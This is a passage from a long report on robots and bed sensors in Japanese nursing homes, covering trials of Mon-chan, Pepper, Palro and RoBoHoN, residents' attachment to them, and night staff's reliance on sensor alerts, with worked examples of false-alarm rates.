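Obayashi, Kodate and Masuyama (2021) tested speech more directly in *Assessing the Impact of an Original Soft Communicative Robot*. They had found that most communication robots had hard shells, felt cold to residents and staff, and needed a table to stand on. With four senior carers at a special nursing home, they developed Mon-chan, a soft toy monster that hangs on the bed rail. A camera and a sensor detect when the resident moves, and Mon-chan then speaks from a script about meals, bedtime or going to the toilet. The team had considered letting residents call for help by voice, but dropped the idea because of the cost and time.

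Thirty residents had a talking Mon-chan by their beds for four weeks. In the last week, the team filmed each resident for three minutes at a time, both with the toy talking and with it silent, and scored their reactions. When the toy was silent, 55.2% of the scores were positive, compared with 42.0% when it talked. The difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that residents preferred silence, but it also gives no evidence that speech made Mon-chan more appealing. The Australian trial of Paro had a similar result for mood.

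Over the same four weeks, the residents' average score for problems with mood, behaviour and social well-being fell from 11.9 to 10.2, a statistically significant improvement. Scores improved for 57% of residents and worsened for 23%. The study had no comparison group, and every resident had the talking version in their room, so Obayashi and colleagues can't tell whether the softness, the speech or something else caused the improvement. Mon-chan's reminders may also be useful even if residents don't smile at them.

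### SoftBank ends production

In *SoftBank shelves its robot Pepper, touted as the first machine with emotions* (Hyuga and Alpeyev, 2021), a SoftBank spokeswoman confirmed that the company had stopped making Pepper the previous August after inventory built up, and said it might start again. But two unnamed sources said a restart would be costly, and one said SoftBank had made only 27,000 Peppers, according to *Softbank ceases Pepper production, cutting jobs*, a Reuters report in the Taipei Times.

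These sources blamed poor sales on the robot's limited functions and unreliability. They blamed its troubled development on clashes between the French engineers and managers in Tokyo. Hyuga and Alpeyev add that the "emotion engine", Pepper's main selling point, switched between states too quickly and unnaturally. SoftBank had supported sales by putting Peppers in its own phone shops, so even 27,000 overstates the demand from outside customers. Nursing homes were only part of the market, so the halt alone doesn't show that they were unhappy with the robot.

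Existing robots could still work after production ended. SoftBank still had a business service in September 2022, and its *Pepper for Biz 基本プラン利用規約* (2022) covers maintenance for robots that customers bought or rented. Two months later, a presenter on HRI Podcast's *Aldebaran Again* (2022) recalled that software updates had stopped and that replacement batteries had sold out everywhere. He was discussing SoftBank's sale of its European robot business, so the situation may have been worse abroad than in Japan. Kolstad and colleagues had counted easy updates among Pepper's advantages, but a home gets them only as long as the supplier provides them. Staff can also lose a robot they rightly trust if replacement batteries are no longer sold.

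No one has published a count of the Peppers in care homes or what happened to them, only single cases such as those at Sakura, the Yokohama home and Ittokai. By 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal, second-hand Peppers were on sale in Japan for a few hundred dollars, usually without a service contract. Buyers wanted them as decorations or toys for children to take apart.

### Was the human shape to blame?

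Takayuki Furuta, a roboticist at Chiba Institute of Technology who had no part in developing Pepper, thinks its human shape was a mistake. He told The Wall Street Journal that people expect human intelligence from a machine that looks human, and that Pepper's technology fell far short. If Pepper was meant to entertain, he said, it should have looked like a dog or a stuffed animal. If he is right, Pepper's appearance made people trust it too much at first, and they gave it up when they discovered its limits.

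Tsutsumu Ishikawa, a technology journalist, had Pepper at home. It couldn't recognise his family or hold a proper conversation, and after a repair it greeted him with "Nice to meet you!" He had expected the robot to remember him. Few people would expect that of a lifting machine, or be hurt if a toy seal forgot them.

The evidence from care homes fits less well. Ittokai complained of too few exercises and too many faults, and a robot dog with the same software and motors would have had both problems. Palro also looks human, and most residents seemed to enjoy it. Mon-chan looks like a monster, yet residents responded no better when it talked. In the government trial, researchers first sorted the robots into human-shaped, animal-shaped and other types, but dropped this scheme when they saw that robots of similar shape had very different effects depending on how staff used them.

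Pepper's job may have mattered more than its body. Paro only has to move and make noises when someone strokes it, so it has few ways to fail visibly. When a robot leads a class or registers visitors, everyone in the room can see when it fails. The human shape probably encouraged managers to give Pepper such jobs, and in that sense Furuta may be right. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to put the same software into a human-shaped and an animal-shaped robot, give both the same job, and ask people what they expected before they met it.

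### Some homes kept theirs

In MHLW's 2025 survey, about four fifths of the owners of communication devices still used them, but this figure isn't specific to talking robots. Fujisoft has released at least three versions of its Palro for care homes, so the robot probably had buyers. SoftBank said in 2021 that Pepper was still doing useful work, but the company's examples were teaching and taking temperatures in hospitals, not work in nursing homes.

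There is little direct evidence of what happens after several years. In early 2025 the Japan Research Institute, a consultancy, reviewed the evidence for the kinds of care technology on the priority list of Japan's health and economy ministries. For communication devices, it found some studies of residents' mood and carers' stress, but they all used different measures. It found no studies of whether the devices saved staff time or helped homes keep their workers, and it concluded that the long-term effect on dementia symptoms was unknown.

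One of the trials in that review suggests that people don't always tire of talking robots. In fiscal 2023 the technology company Mitsubishi Research Institute DCS tested its own robot exercise programme with 32 people who lived at a health facility or came for day care. Their opinion of the exercises tended to improve with repetition, and more of them said clearly that they enjoyed them. By the company's own measure, they also kept up their walking ability over the short trial. But the company had a product to sell, and even it found no evidence that the robot saved the staff work.

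## Do residents come to trust or depend on their robots?

There is hardly any direct evidence of how far nursing-home residents trust robots. Some older people in Japan have become attached to talking robots within a few months, and a few have had trouble coping without them, but nearly all of these people lived in their own homes. People can also enjoy a robot's exercise class more each time and still not miss the robot when it breaks down.

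### Liking, believing and needing

A resident likes a robot if she enjoys having it around. She believes it if she accepts what it tells her, such as what day it is, or thinks the feelings it displays are real. She needs it if she copes worse without it. Researchers often combine these under "acceptance" or "attachment", but they don't always occur together. A woman may love stroking Paro while knowing that it is a machine, and a man may believe a robot about the date without caring about the robot. Believing a robot is closest to trusting it, and needing it is closest to depending on it, but a resident can like a robot without doing either.

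Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, but the questions can influence the answers. Someone asked to rate how truthful a robot is may start to think of it as something that could lie. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues (2021) therefore tested trust questionnaires by letting people mark any item they thought did not apply to robots.

Dementia also makes trust harder to measure, because to rate her trust in a robot, a resident has to remember how it behaved, keep the question in mind and choose a point on a scale. For *Longitudinal changes following the introduction of socially assistive robots in nursing homes*, Otaka, Sato and colleagues (2024) studied Palro in two nursing homes but interviewed only staff, because the residents typically had trouble explaining past events in order.

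Questionnaires are the most common method in research on robots for older people generally. The review *Methodologies Used to Study the Feasibility, Usability, Efficacy, and Effectiveness of Social Robots For Elderly Adults* found them in 26 of 33 studies. When participants have cognitive problems, researchers more often rely on observers. In *Use of Social Robots in Mental Health and Well-Being Research* (2019), a review of studies that mostly involved such people, care staff recorded mood and behaviour in six studies and researchers filled in tracking sheets in three. Only three studies used participants' own reports. In *An Acceptance Test for Assistive Robots*, a therapist guides a person with dementia through activities with Pepper while an observer rates the person's reactions.

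Observers can count how often a resident talks to the robot, touches it, smiles at it or asks for it. These are reasonable signs that she likes the robot but weak evidence that she trusts it, since a resident who talks to Paro may be confiding in it or amusing the woman next to her. Asking for the robot is the best of these signs that a resident depends on it, but one with severe memory loss may be calmer with a robot and never ask for it because she doesn't remember that it exists.

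Some people with dementia can answer for themselves. In *Cultural Feasibility of Conversational Robots for Dementia Care in India*, 11 people with dementia completed a questionnaire that included questions about trust. *Co-creating an Outcome Measure for Social Robots in Dementia Care* (Martin, Teng and Robillard, 2025) describes the first stage of designing a questionnaire for people with dementia to answer, with help from them, their carers and health workers. Such a measure would be most useful in mild dementia, and researchers would still need observers for many nursing-home residents.

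### Five women and a talking robot

RoBoHoN, a humanoid robot made by Sharp, is just under 20 centimetres tall, costs about 100,000 yen and talks from prepared scripts. *Social robot for older adults with cognitive decline* (Figueroa, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of RoBoHoN in the private homes of five women in Osaka, aged 84 to 89, who lived alone. Three had early cognitive decline and two had a diagnosis of psychosis. Before the trial they scored between 23 and 27 out of 30 on a standard test of mental ability, so they were much less impaired than many nursing-home residents.

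They had the robot for 43 to 134 days. It said good morning at seven and good night at ten, and in between it sang, exercised or started talking at random times to get the woman's attention. She could talk to it whenever she liked, without a carer or researcher to lead the session.

Whenever the robot detected sound, it made a recording, turned its head towards the source and took a photograph. This produced about 814,000 recordings, but many were of the television. Figueroa and colleagues therefore kept only those where the photograph showed a face close to the robot and turned towards it, which left about 59,000. By this count, the women averaged between 85 and 285 recordings a day.

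The women talked to the robot less towards the end than in the first week, but the decline seemed to level off. Figueroa and colleagues show the weekly figures only in a chart, which leaves out one woman who spent two months in hospital. The group average exaggerates any decline, because a woman who averaged 285 recordings a day had the robot for only 43 days. The average would have dropped when she left even if the others were talking as much as before. The researchers also compared activity with the first week, which partly avoids this problem.

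The count is rough. Figueroa and colleagues checked their filter on 114 recordings and found that about four in ten of those it kept were not speech to the robot, and that it missed a quarter of the recordings that were. These 114 can't have been typical, because the filter kept 45% of them but only 7% of the full set, so its error rate on the full set is unknown. The researchers had also recruited women who were keen to have a robot.

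Still, the women kept talking to the robot for weeks or months, and some talked to it as they would to a person. The woman who went to hospital worried about the robot and asked her doctor to let her go home sooner. Another apologised to it when she came home late, and her family said she talked to it more and more even when it didn't respond properly. Her fondness evidently did not depend on how well it could hold a conversation, so the number of recordings is a poor measure of trust.

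The researchers had first tried the robot with an 88-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease who lived in serviced housing, with staff nearby. She kept it for six months, and the trial with the other five women began three months in. She could converse for only a turn or two. She hugged the robot until it fell and broke its neck, so the researchers fixed its replacement to a bedside table. She and the staff reported that she stayed interested in the robot and seemed to have begun looking after it. Her situation was closer to life in a nursing home, but she was only one person and had her own robot.

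### What happened when researchers took the robot away

In *Long-term effect of the absence of a companion robot on older adults*, Yamazaki, Nishio and colleagues (2023) tested whether people needed a robot by taking it away. The 13 participants, including the five women from the voice trial, had an average age of 83. Twelve lived in private homes and one in a private room in a nursing home. They had a RoBoHoN for one to four months.

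The Osaka University researchers gave participants questionnaires when they removed the robot and again two months later. They adapted a questionnaire about close relationships by rewording its questions to be about robots instead of people. They also asked about loneliness and interviewed the participants and their relatives or carers.

| Average score | At removal | Two months later |
|---|---|---|
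| Feels close to the robot (1–5) | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Satisfied with the relationship with the robot (1–5) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Feels lonely (1–5) | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Avoids closeness with the robot (1–7) | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Avoids closeness with other people (1–7) | 4.3 | 4.3 |

Only the rise in loneliness was statistically significant. Both times, the participants were also significantly more comfortable being close to the robot than to people. Yamazaki and colleagues conclude that attachment to the robot outlasted its removal, and the closeness score supports this. The adapted questionnaire is harder to interpret. One item is the statement that the person doesn't often worry about being abandoned by robots, and people may agree with it either because they feel secure with the robot or because they find the idea absurd.

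Twelve of the 13 people interviewed said they had felt lonely after the robot left. Nine got over it within a week, usually because housework, health problems or day care took up their attention. The other three felt lonely for a month or more. Nobody regretted having had the robot.

These answers seem to conflict with the loneliness scores, which were a point higher after two months, long after most people said they had adjusted. People may have stopped missing the robot but still been lonely for other reasons. The researchers had not measured everyone's loneliness before the robot came and had no comparison group, so they can't tell whether removing it made people lonelier than they had been originally or only ended a temporary improvement.

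The sample may also leave out some of the most attached people. Three others bought their own RoBoHoN when the loan ended, so the researchers could not observe how they coped without one.

The participant in the nursing home came closest to dependence. She was 83 and had screamed and yelled every day before the robot arrived. Her carer realised only after the robot was taken away that talking to it had helped keep her quiet. She then screamed more often, especially at night, and still hadn't adjusted after two months. While she had the robot, she had also become more aggressive towards certain residents, and staff thought she saw it as being on her side. The carer advised against bringing it back if it was going to be taken away again.

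Her case resembles that of the woman at Sakura who refused to eat or sleep without Paro. Two cases are too few to tell how common such dependence is, but a home that borrows a robot should decide before the loan starts what it will do if a resident can't cope without the robot.

### Attachment over 18 months

Five women, apparently the same five as in the voice trial, got the robot back after two months and kept it for another 18 months. *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* (2026) reports that four of them wanted to keep it at the end, although the psychological tests showed no consistent benefit. The fifth had talked to it daily but declined because it repeated itself. Several women were less lonely after four months, but overall the improvement did not last. The researchers have no speech recordings from the last ten months, so they can't say whether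 the women talked to it as much as before.

One of the women, who had psychosis, sometimes blamed an imaginary animal when the robot answered badly or fell silent. Failures she explained this way gave her no reason to trust the robot less. Another woman cared whether she had the same robot. She became confused when the researchers replaced hers with one that looked the same, because its count of days since it was first switched on had restarted.

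*A Conversational Robot for Cognitively Impaired Older People Who Live Alone* (Nagata, Satake and colleagues, 2025) reports a 16-week trial of RoBoHoN that nine of 11 people completed. No psychological measure changed significantly. At least seven of the nine match people in the removal study by age, sex and test score, so this is not independent evidence. But the interviews add evidence that closeness can take time. One relative began to find the robot cute only in the second or third month, and another said her mother needed about three months to learn to talk to it well. One of the two people who dropped out was annoyed that the robot kept interrupting her video calls with her family.

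Nursing-home residents have carers and other residents around them, so they may need a robot less than someone who lives alone and may hear no other voice all day. Residents also usually have to share the robot, and staff decide when they can have it, so they have less chance to build a daily habit around it. On the other hand, their dementia is often more severe, and they can't easily buy a replacement or go out to find other company.

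### Robot pets and Palro in nursing homes

Residents' attachment to a robot would be more worrying if it reduced their contact with people. Okabe, Sakane and colleagues studied this in *Mood and behavioural effects of social robots in conversation situations* (2025), using aibo, Sony's robot dog. Ten pairs of one resident and one staff member at a care facility talked for 20 minutes with aibo present and 20 minutes without it. Both residents and staff were in a better mood after the conversation with aibo present. But during that conversation staff spoke less, residents spoke about as much as they did without aibo, and the discussion was shallower.

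This could simply mean that the pairs enjoyed watching the dog, which is a fine way to spend 20 minutes. It would be a problem if such visits replaced the conversations in which a carer learns that a resident is in pain or afraid. The carers whom Nakamura and colleagues observed with Pepper did not talk less with residents. However, Pepper had taken over part of their work in exercise classes, whereas aibo distracted people from a conversation already under way. Neither study lasted long enough to show whether residents came to prefer the robot.

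Lovot, a warm robot on wheels that makes sounds but doesn't talk, is meant to encourage attachment. No published Japanese trial seems to have followed residents with Lovot for three months or more. *Nonverbal AI-Based Communication Robot for Staff in Disaster-Affected Care Facilities* (Matsumoto and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with staff at two facilities in Noto, where an earthquake hit in 2024. The staff had Lovot for two weeks, went without it for two weeks, and then had it for another two. The 49 staff in the analysis showed no significant change in well-being. Staff in the dementia unit tended to interact with Lovot more in the second period, and staff in the general unit less, but a Covid-19 outbreak had interrupted the trial in the general unit. None of these differences remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

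One of the two homes in the Palro study had used the robot for about five years, the longest recent case. Staff there said that residents had learned Palro's mealtime exercises so well that they generally did them without looking at the robot. These residents had formed a habit but did not seem to need the robot to keep it up. A few others clearly showed that they disliked Palro, and staff stopped using it with them.

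The staff may have depended on Palro more than the residents did. One staff member said that while Palro held the other residents' attention, carers could look after a person with dementia "without worry". A carer who does this relies on Palro to keep the group occupied, which is reasonable if Palro usually does so and somebody would notice a resident getting up. Otaka and colleagues interviewed only five people at this home, including its manager and chairman, and did not measure how often Palro lost the group's attention.

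### Do robots deceive people with dementia?

In a 2002 passage that Yamazaki and colleagues quote, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that people can benefit significantly from a robot pet only if they mistake it, consciously or not, for a real animal. He says that people who do this delude themselves and violate a weak duty to see the world as it is. He concludes that it is unethical to design and make robots that presuppose or encourage this mistake. A related argument, from Kant, is that deceiving people treats them as objects to manipulate, even if they end up happier.

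Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Social robots for people with dementia*, warn that a robot's apparent emotions may comfort people but also lead them to overestimate what it can do. A resident who thinks a robot understands her may tell it about chest pain instead of telling a nurse.

Sparrow's argument fails if people can take comfort in a robot without believing anything false about it, much as novels move readers who know that the characters don't exist. Sweeney thinks that users knowingly go along with a robot's pretence, unlike Wiley, a five-year-old in another philosopher's thought experiment, whose sister tricks him into believing that his blackboard is talking to him.

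Some participants in the removal study gave the same reply. One woman said she had never felt deceived and wished the robot were more talkative. Another participant's daughter agreed that the robot had no feelings and said that for the two of them it was "a robot, but not a mere robot". The Australian trial of Paro also counts against Sparrow's first claim. The working seal improved mood no more than the same seal switched off, which suggests that people don't need a convincing imitation of an animal to feel better.

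But people who can explain that they are pretending are the least likely to be deceived. A resident with advanced dementia may be more like Wiley, and she can't agree to a pretence she doesn't recognise. Anyone who defends giving her a robot has to argue that her comfort matters more than the false belief, or that the belief does her no harm. That is reasonable if she is calmer and still eats, sleeps and sees other people, but much less so if the robot mainly makes it easier for staff to leave her alone.

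### Do residents think the robot is alive?

Residents' behaviour towards a robot doesn't prove what they believe about it. Some women made a cushion for RoBoHoN or kept a cooling pack near it after it mentioned the heat. In homes that used Paro, residents occasionally tried to feed it. They may have believed the robot could feel uncomfortable or hungry, or they may have been playing. Yamazaki and colleagues cite a study in which owners of robot vacuum cleaners tidied up to make the machine's job easier and sometimes gave it a day off, though presumably few of them thought it was alive.

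Two months after the removal, the researchers asked participants what the robot meant to them. Ten of the 13 saw it as more than a machine, with answers including "brother", "grandchild" and "friend". The other three called it a robot or nothing special. People may use a word such as "grandchild" out of affection while knowing what the robot is. But one woman said it reassured her that the robot "shared the same feelings" as she did, which sounds more like a belief about its inner life. Wang and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of people with dementia and social robots but could not determine which design features lead to deception. So nobody knows how common it is for nursing-home residents to think that the robot is alive.

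A false belief about what the robot does with information may matter more in practice. One woman in the removal study said she could tell RoBoHoN anything because it wouldn't pass it on. She may have meant only that it didn't gossip, which was true. But the robot sent her speech to a server for recognition, and the researchers kept recordings and photographs. She and her family had agreed to this after a detailed explanation. A woman in the 18-month study, apparently the same one, sometimes felt the robot was watching her. She could have known that it was a machine and still trusted it too much with her secrets. Staff can remind a resident that a robot records what she says without telling her to stop treating it as a friend.

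## Do night staff rely too much on bed sensors?

Hardly any homes have stopped using their bed sensors, so night staff could still rely on them too much. That can't happen with a social robot such as Pepper once a home has put it in storage. A night worker who stays out of a room because the sensor hasn't sent an alert relies on it all night. In most homes with sensors, staff still make regular rounds, but in one in five they don't. Whether those homes rely on their sensors too much depends on how often the sensors miss something, which is largely unknown.

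### How a signal becomes a decision

A bed sensor's pad registers small changes in pressure or vibration through the mattress. Software separates large movements, such as turning over, from the small, regular movements of breathing and heartbeat. It uses both to estimate whether the resident is asleep, awake, sitting up or out of bed. Staff choose which states trigger an alert for each resident. The system sends the alert over the home's wireless network to a handset or screen, and the worker decides whether to go at once, finish another task first or ignore it.

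Other sensors have different weaknesses. According to MHLW's 2021 study of safe use, a pressure mat on the floor reacts when a resident steps on it but misses one who steps over it. Furniture and other surroundings can interfere with infrared sensors. A camera lets the worker see the resident before going to the room, and 32% of the homes using monitoring devices in 2025 had at least one camera.

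Homes use these devices most often to guard against falls. In MHLW's 2019–20 survey, 84% of owners used them to prevent falls or detect falls early, and 46% used them to decide whether staff needed to enter a room.

Silence from a bed sensor is harder to interpret than an alert, which gives the worker something to check. Without an alert, a worker in the corridor cannot tell whether the resident is asleep, the pad missed a movement, somebody paused the sensor, or the network is down.

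### Most homes still go round at night

In its 2025 survey, MHLW asked the 2,705 facilities using monitoring sensors how they had changed their night work, and allowed them to give more than one answer.

| Change since the sensors arrived | Share of facilities |
|---|---|
| Replaced fixed rounds with visits based on residents' condition | 40.4% |
| Made rounds less often | 35.8% |
| Limited rounds to certain residents or areas | 20.8% |
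| Cut the number of night staff | 3.3% |
| Did not change the rounds | 25.0% |

In answer to another question, 77.6% of the facilities said they still made regular rounds for residents who need visits at night, most often every two or three hours. A further 20.0% went to individual rooms only when there was a reason, such as an alert. At least 487 facilities said both that they had replaced fixed rounds and that they still made regular ones, so many must have dropped the rounds for only some residents. About half of the 2,705 facilities came from MHLW's added sample of bonus claimants, so the changes are probably less common among ordinary homes.

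Interviews show that one health facility cut its rounds from six a night to two, while a welfare facility stopped visiting just to check on people in units where every bed has a sensor. The welfare facility continued these visits in units where only some beds have one. It also found that alerts were rarest between two and three in the morning and moved staff breaks to that hour. That is sensible if somebody else stays on duty, but the facility is assuming that few alerts mean few dangers.

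Staff who give up rounds aren't necessarily relying too much on sensors, because rounds are a poor way to catch a fall. A worker who spends one minute in each room every two hours sees each resident for less than 1% of the night. Even a mediocre sensor will detect far more residents getting up than rounds will. Rounds can also wake people, and 46% of the facilities agreed that residents slept better after the home changed its rounds.

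Rounds are most useful when a sensor fails. If a resident falls at a random moment and no alert sounds, staff who make rounds every two hours will find her after an average of one hour, compared with three hours if they make rounds every six. If they make no rounds, they may not find her until morning.

Some homes may rely on their sensors too little. Of the 677 homes that had not changed their rounds, 58% had decided that their residents' condition didn't allow it, but 24% said staff felt uneasy about changing. Staff who walk every round and also answer every alert have more work than before they had sensors. About a fifth of all facilities using sensors said responding to alerts had increased the number of visits.

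Reliance can also grow with experience. At one specified facility that MHLW interviewed, staff resisted the new devices at first but later couldn't imagine working without them. At another facility, some residents asked staff to keep coming at night, and staff took time to explain that they could see the residents on a monitor. The residents eventually accepted this, so they now depend on the monitor too, although they can't check whether anyone is watching it.

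### How far a home may cut its night staff

Japan sets a minimum number of night workers for welfare facilities, health facilities and short-stay services. Providers with sensors can apply for a lower minimum.

| Residents | Ordinary minimum | Minimum with sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 26–60 | 2 workers | 1.6 workers |
| 61–80 | 3 workers | 2.4 workers |
| 81–100 | 4 workers | 3.2 workers |

The fractions refer to working hours. A home can meet the requirement of 1.6 workers with one person who works all night and another who works 60% of it. That leaves one worker alone with up to 60 residents for the rest of the night.

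In MHLW's random sample, only 64 of 1,476 services (4.3%) used the lower minimum for night staffing. Of all 170 services in the survey that did so, about half said they had sensors anyway, 32% wanted to improve their finances and 27% had trouble finding night staff. About a quarter worried about residents suddenly falling ill or becoming distressed, which a bed sensor can report. About a third worried about coping with a disaster, when a sensor can't help carry residents out of the building.

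MHLW has also loosened the requirements for the night-staffing bonus, which it first relaxed for sensor users in 2018. The bonus normally requires one worker more than the minimum. A home with sensors for at least 10% of its residents now needs only 0.9 of an extra worker, and a home with sensors for all residents needs 0.6. About 8% of eligible services in the random sample claimed the bonus on these relaxed terms. Homes that did so reported an average of 3.18 night workers, down from 3.43. Nearly half of the homes that claimed the bonus on the ordinary terms said they had no plans to reduce staff.

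Managers therefore seem willing to let sensors change the rounds but reluctant to use them to replace staff. When a home does cut night staff, it becomes harder to stop relying on the sensors. One specified facility went from three night workers to two and moved the third to the morning. Its staff remained uneasy, and managers have had to explain repeatedly whom to call in an emergency. If the two remaining night workers stopped trusting the sensors, they would struggle to resume the rounds that three people used to make.

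### Why most alerts can be false

Even a good sensor can produce mostly false alerts. In an invented example, sensors in a nursing home check 40 residents once an hour for ten hours, making 400 checks a night. In four of those checks, the resident is in danger, for example because she is getting up without the help she needs. If the sensors detect 95% of dangers and give a false alarm in 5% of the other checks, staff will receive about 4 correct alerts and 20 false ones.

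- True alerts: 4 × 0.95 = 3.8 a night
- False alerts: 396 × 0.05 = 19.8 a night
- Share of alerts that are real: 3.8 ÷ 23.6 = about 16%
- Missed dangers: 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 a night, or one every five nights

A worker who responds to an alert will find nothing wrong about five times in six, because safe checks outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1. When the sensor is silent, staying away is the right decision about 99.95% of the time.

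This experience can lead the worker to trust the sensor's alerts too little and its silence too much. After weeks of wasted visits, she may start finishing other tasks before she responds to an alert. She may also stop looking in at all if the rooms have been quiet for weeks. A survey question about whether she trusts the sensor would not distinguish between these two problems.

The size of the error is also a poor measure of the harm. If a night worker believes that a silent sensor always means the resident is safe, she overestimates the accuracy of that silence by only 0.05 percentage points. But one night in five, a resident is still in danger without anyone knowing.

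Changing the sensitivity trades one problem for the other. The figures in this table are also invented.

| Setting | Dangers detected | False-alarm rate | Alerts a night | Share that are real | Missed dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very sensitive | 99% | 15% | 63 | 6% | One in 25 nights |
| As in the example | 95% | 5% | 24 | 16% | One in 5 nights |
| Less sensitive | 80% | 1% | 7 | 45% | Four in 5 nights |

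Staff who are tired of false alarms will prefer the last setting, where nearly half the alerts are real, but it misses four times as many dangers as the original setting. The right choice depends on how often staff still make their rounds.

A home can also put sensors only where they are most useful. One home in the 2021 study had planned to equip every bed, but it decided that this would only add needless alarms, so it limited the sensors to residents who needed them. Suppose the invented home did the same, and that ten residents accounted for three of the four nightly dangers. It would then have about eight alerts a night, and 37% of them would be real. The fourth danger would arise in a room without a sensor, where staff could catch it only on a round.

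The productivity bonus encourages homes to use more sensors, because its higher tier requires one for every resident. According to MHLW's summary of the interviews, some residents at one health facility with sensors on every bed set off so many alerts that staff had to keep going to their rooms. The facility bought some cameras so that staff could check on residents before going.

In the 2025 survey, 32% of the facilities using sensors had doubts about their accuracy, and 13% said the amount of information made it harder to decide what to do first. But 66% said sensors had helped them set priorities, for instance when several residents called at once. MHLW doesn't report whether the homes with doubts were the ones that kept their rounds. If they were, they may be relying on the sensors about as much as they should.

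### Accidents and near misses

For the 2021 study, the consultancy Mitsubishi Research Institute wrote to 1,517 homes and services known to have care robots, and 639 replied. In the previous year, 29 of them (4.5%) had had an accident involving a care robot in which someone needed medical attention. Separately, 89 (13.9%) reported a near miss. Homes with accidents typically reported one, and those with near misses typically reported two. These counts cover all care robots, but most of the cases the researchers collected involved monitoring devices.

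The true number of near misses must be much higher than the number reported. The questionnaire's definition included false alarms and missed alarms that could have led to an accident, yet 79% of the homes reported no near misses in a year. Many homes probably reported only the incidents that had frightened someone.

Data from homes with a committee on the safe use of devices support this explanation. Of those 195 homes, 24% reported a near miss, compared with 9% of the other 444. Committees are unlikely to make sensors more dangerous. Homes with committees may have more devices, but they probably also record more of what goes wrong.

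The researchers also interviewed six homes about specific incidents. Several involved silence or a reassuring picture that turned out to be wrong.

| What went wrong | What happened |
|---|---|
| Buttons | About two weeks after the sensors arrived, staff unused to the buttons failed to activate one. They noticed too late, and a resident fell and broke a bone. |
| Alert setting | The home had chosen a setting that delayed the alert by about five minutes. Staff found the resident already standing. |
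| Handset | A worker ran with the handset in a pocket, accidentally pressed the volume button and missed an alert. |
| Video | The picture lagged. It showed a resident safely in bed who was in fact already walking or had fallen. |
| Pause button | Staff paused a sensor and forgot to switch it back on. |
| Sensor | The sensor sometimes lost sensitivity. Staff restarted it and sometimes went round every hour. |

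The sensor was at fault only in the last row. In the others, the home lost the warning between the sensor and the worker. A manufacturer's laboratory detection rate would leave out most of these failures. If the sensor in the invented home detected 95% of dangers but 5% of those alerts never reached anyone, staff would learn of only about 90% and miss nearly twice as many dangers as the sensor did.

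Not all of these cases show over-reliance. The worker with the muted handset may have been making every round as usual. The video case is the clearest, because staff concluded from the picture that the resident was fine and so had no reason to go. The broken bone happened when the sensors were new and staff had not yet learned to operate them. Anyone can forget to end a pause, and this may become more likely once staff are so used to the sensor that they no longer think about it.

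### Do sensors prevent accidents?

In MHLW's 2025 results, 73.9% of the 2,769 sensor owners felt that the sensors helped prevent accidents and near misses, close to the 79.6% who had bought them for that purpose.

The figure was much lower for another question in the same survey, where only 22.3% of the 3,162 facilities that claimed the productivity bonus said that accidents and near misses had decreased. Some of the 3,162 had no sensors, but even if every facility that reported a decrease had them, the share among sensor users would be about 31%.

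Both answers can be honest, because a manager may remember several residents whom staff reached in time even though the total number of falls stayed the same. Sensors can also reveal near misses that nobody would have seen, which raises the recorded number even as care gets safer. But some of the residents whom staff reached in time would have got to the toilet safely on their own. The 73.9% figure is good evidence that owners value sensors for safety, but weak evidence that residents fall less.

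The 4.5% of homes with accidents doesn't show whether staff rely too much on sensors either. An accident involving a sensor might have happened without it, and the sensor may have prevented ten others in the same home. A fair test would compare falls per thousand nights before and after homes installed sensors, ideally alongside similar homes without them. Homes should have some of the records for this, since in the 2019–20 survey 79% of them looked at accidents and near misses, among other things, when they assessed their sensors.

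Error rates are harder to find. Makers rarely publish them, and MHLW's survey didn't cover how many alerts were real or how many dangers the sensors missed. A home could measure part of this itself by having staff note what they find each time they answer an alert. In two weeks, the invented home would collect about 330 alerts, enough to estimate the share that are real. But its sensors would miss only about three dangers if they detected 95% of them and about six if they detected 90%, and chance alone could easily produce that difference.

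Staff can learn within weeks how far to trust a bed sensor's alerts, but they may need many months to learn how far they can assume a resident is safe when there is no alert. They discover a danger the sensor missed only if the resident is hurt or somebody happens to look in, so a home that stops its rounds has much less chance of finding out whether stopping them was safe.

### What the safety guidance tells homes to do

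The 2021 study led to a safety guide for managers. Under the guide, managers should put someone in charge of the devices, assess the risks before introducing them and decide which residents each device suits. They should review that decision after any near miss or change in a resident's health, such as a hospital stay. Staff should train on a device before they depend on it, and the home should check it regularly and have a plan for when it fails.

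Under "Don't over-trust", one of its ten headings, the guide warns against expecting too much of a device or using it for things it can't do. This is sound advice, but a night worker can't tell from it whether three rounds are enough. She would need to know how often the sensors in her nursing home miss something.

The advice on checks is easier to follow, and it addresses the failures that staff can't hear. Night staff at some of the homes interviewed inspect the sensors at the start of each shift. The home with the muted handset gave its workers waist pouches. The home with the delayed alert now has a committee that checks each resident's settings.

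In the 2021 study, 84% of homes had no manual for accidents involving their devices, and 41% had not assessed the risks beforehand. By 2025, according to MHLW, 35% of the facilities using sensors checked them for faults on a schedule, 50% from time to time and 12% never. More than half saw problems with safety at night, but only about a third of those facilities had begun to deal with them. The clearest case of over-reliance would be a home that has given up its rounds and never checks its sensors, but MHLW's figures don't show how many homes do both.

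Training can't prevent every lapse. When staff forgot to restart a paused sensor, the home could only tell them to remember, because the device had no timer. A sensor that restarted automatically after a few minutes would be safer.

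## Is fading novelty the right explanation?

Night staff who get used to a bed sensor usually keep using it. Yet when a home puts away a social robot, people often say that everyone got used to it and lost interest, as the executive at Ittokai said of Pepper. Novelty does fade, but most of the other changes in a robot's first year or two also reduce its use.

### What the novelty account predicts

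According to the novelty account, curiosity inflates the early use of a robot, and use then falls to a level that depends on how useful the robot is. A simple curve describes this:

**U(t) = U_end + (U_start − U_end) × e^(−t/T)**

U(t) is the amount of use at time t, U_start is the use on the first day, and U_end is the lasting level. T sets how fast use falls. About 37% of the initial use above U_end remains after time T, and about 5% remains after 3T.

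In a hypothetical home, residents use a talking robot ten times a day at first and eventually three times a day, and T is four weeks. Over a four-week trial, they would average 3 + 7 × (1 − e^(−1)) = 7.4 uses a day, about two and a half times the long-term level.

| Length of trial | Average uses a day | Uses on the last day | Average compared with lasting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 9.6 | 9.3 | 3.2 times |
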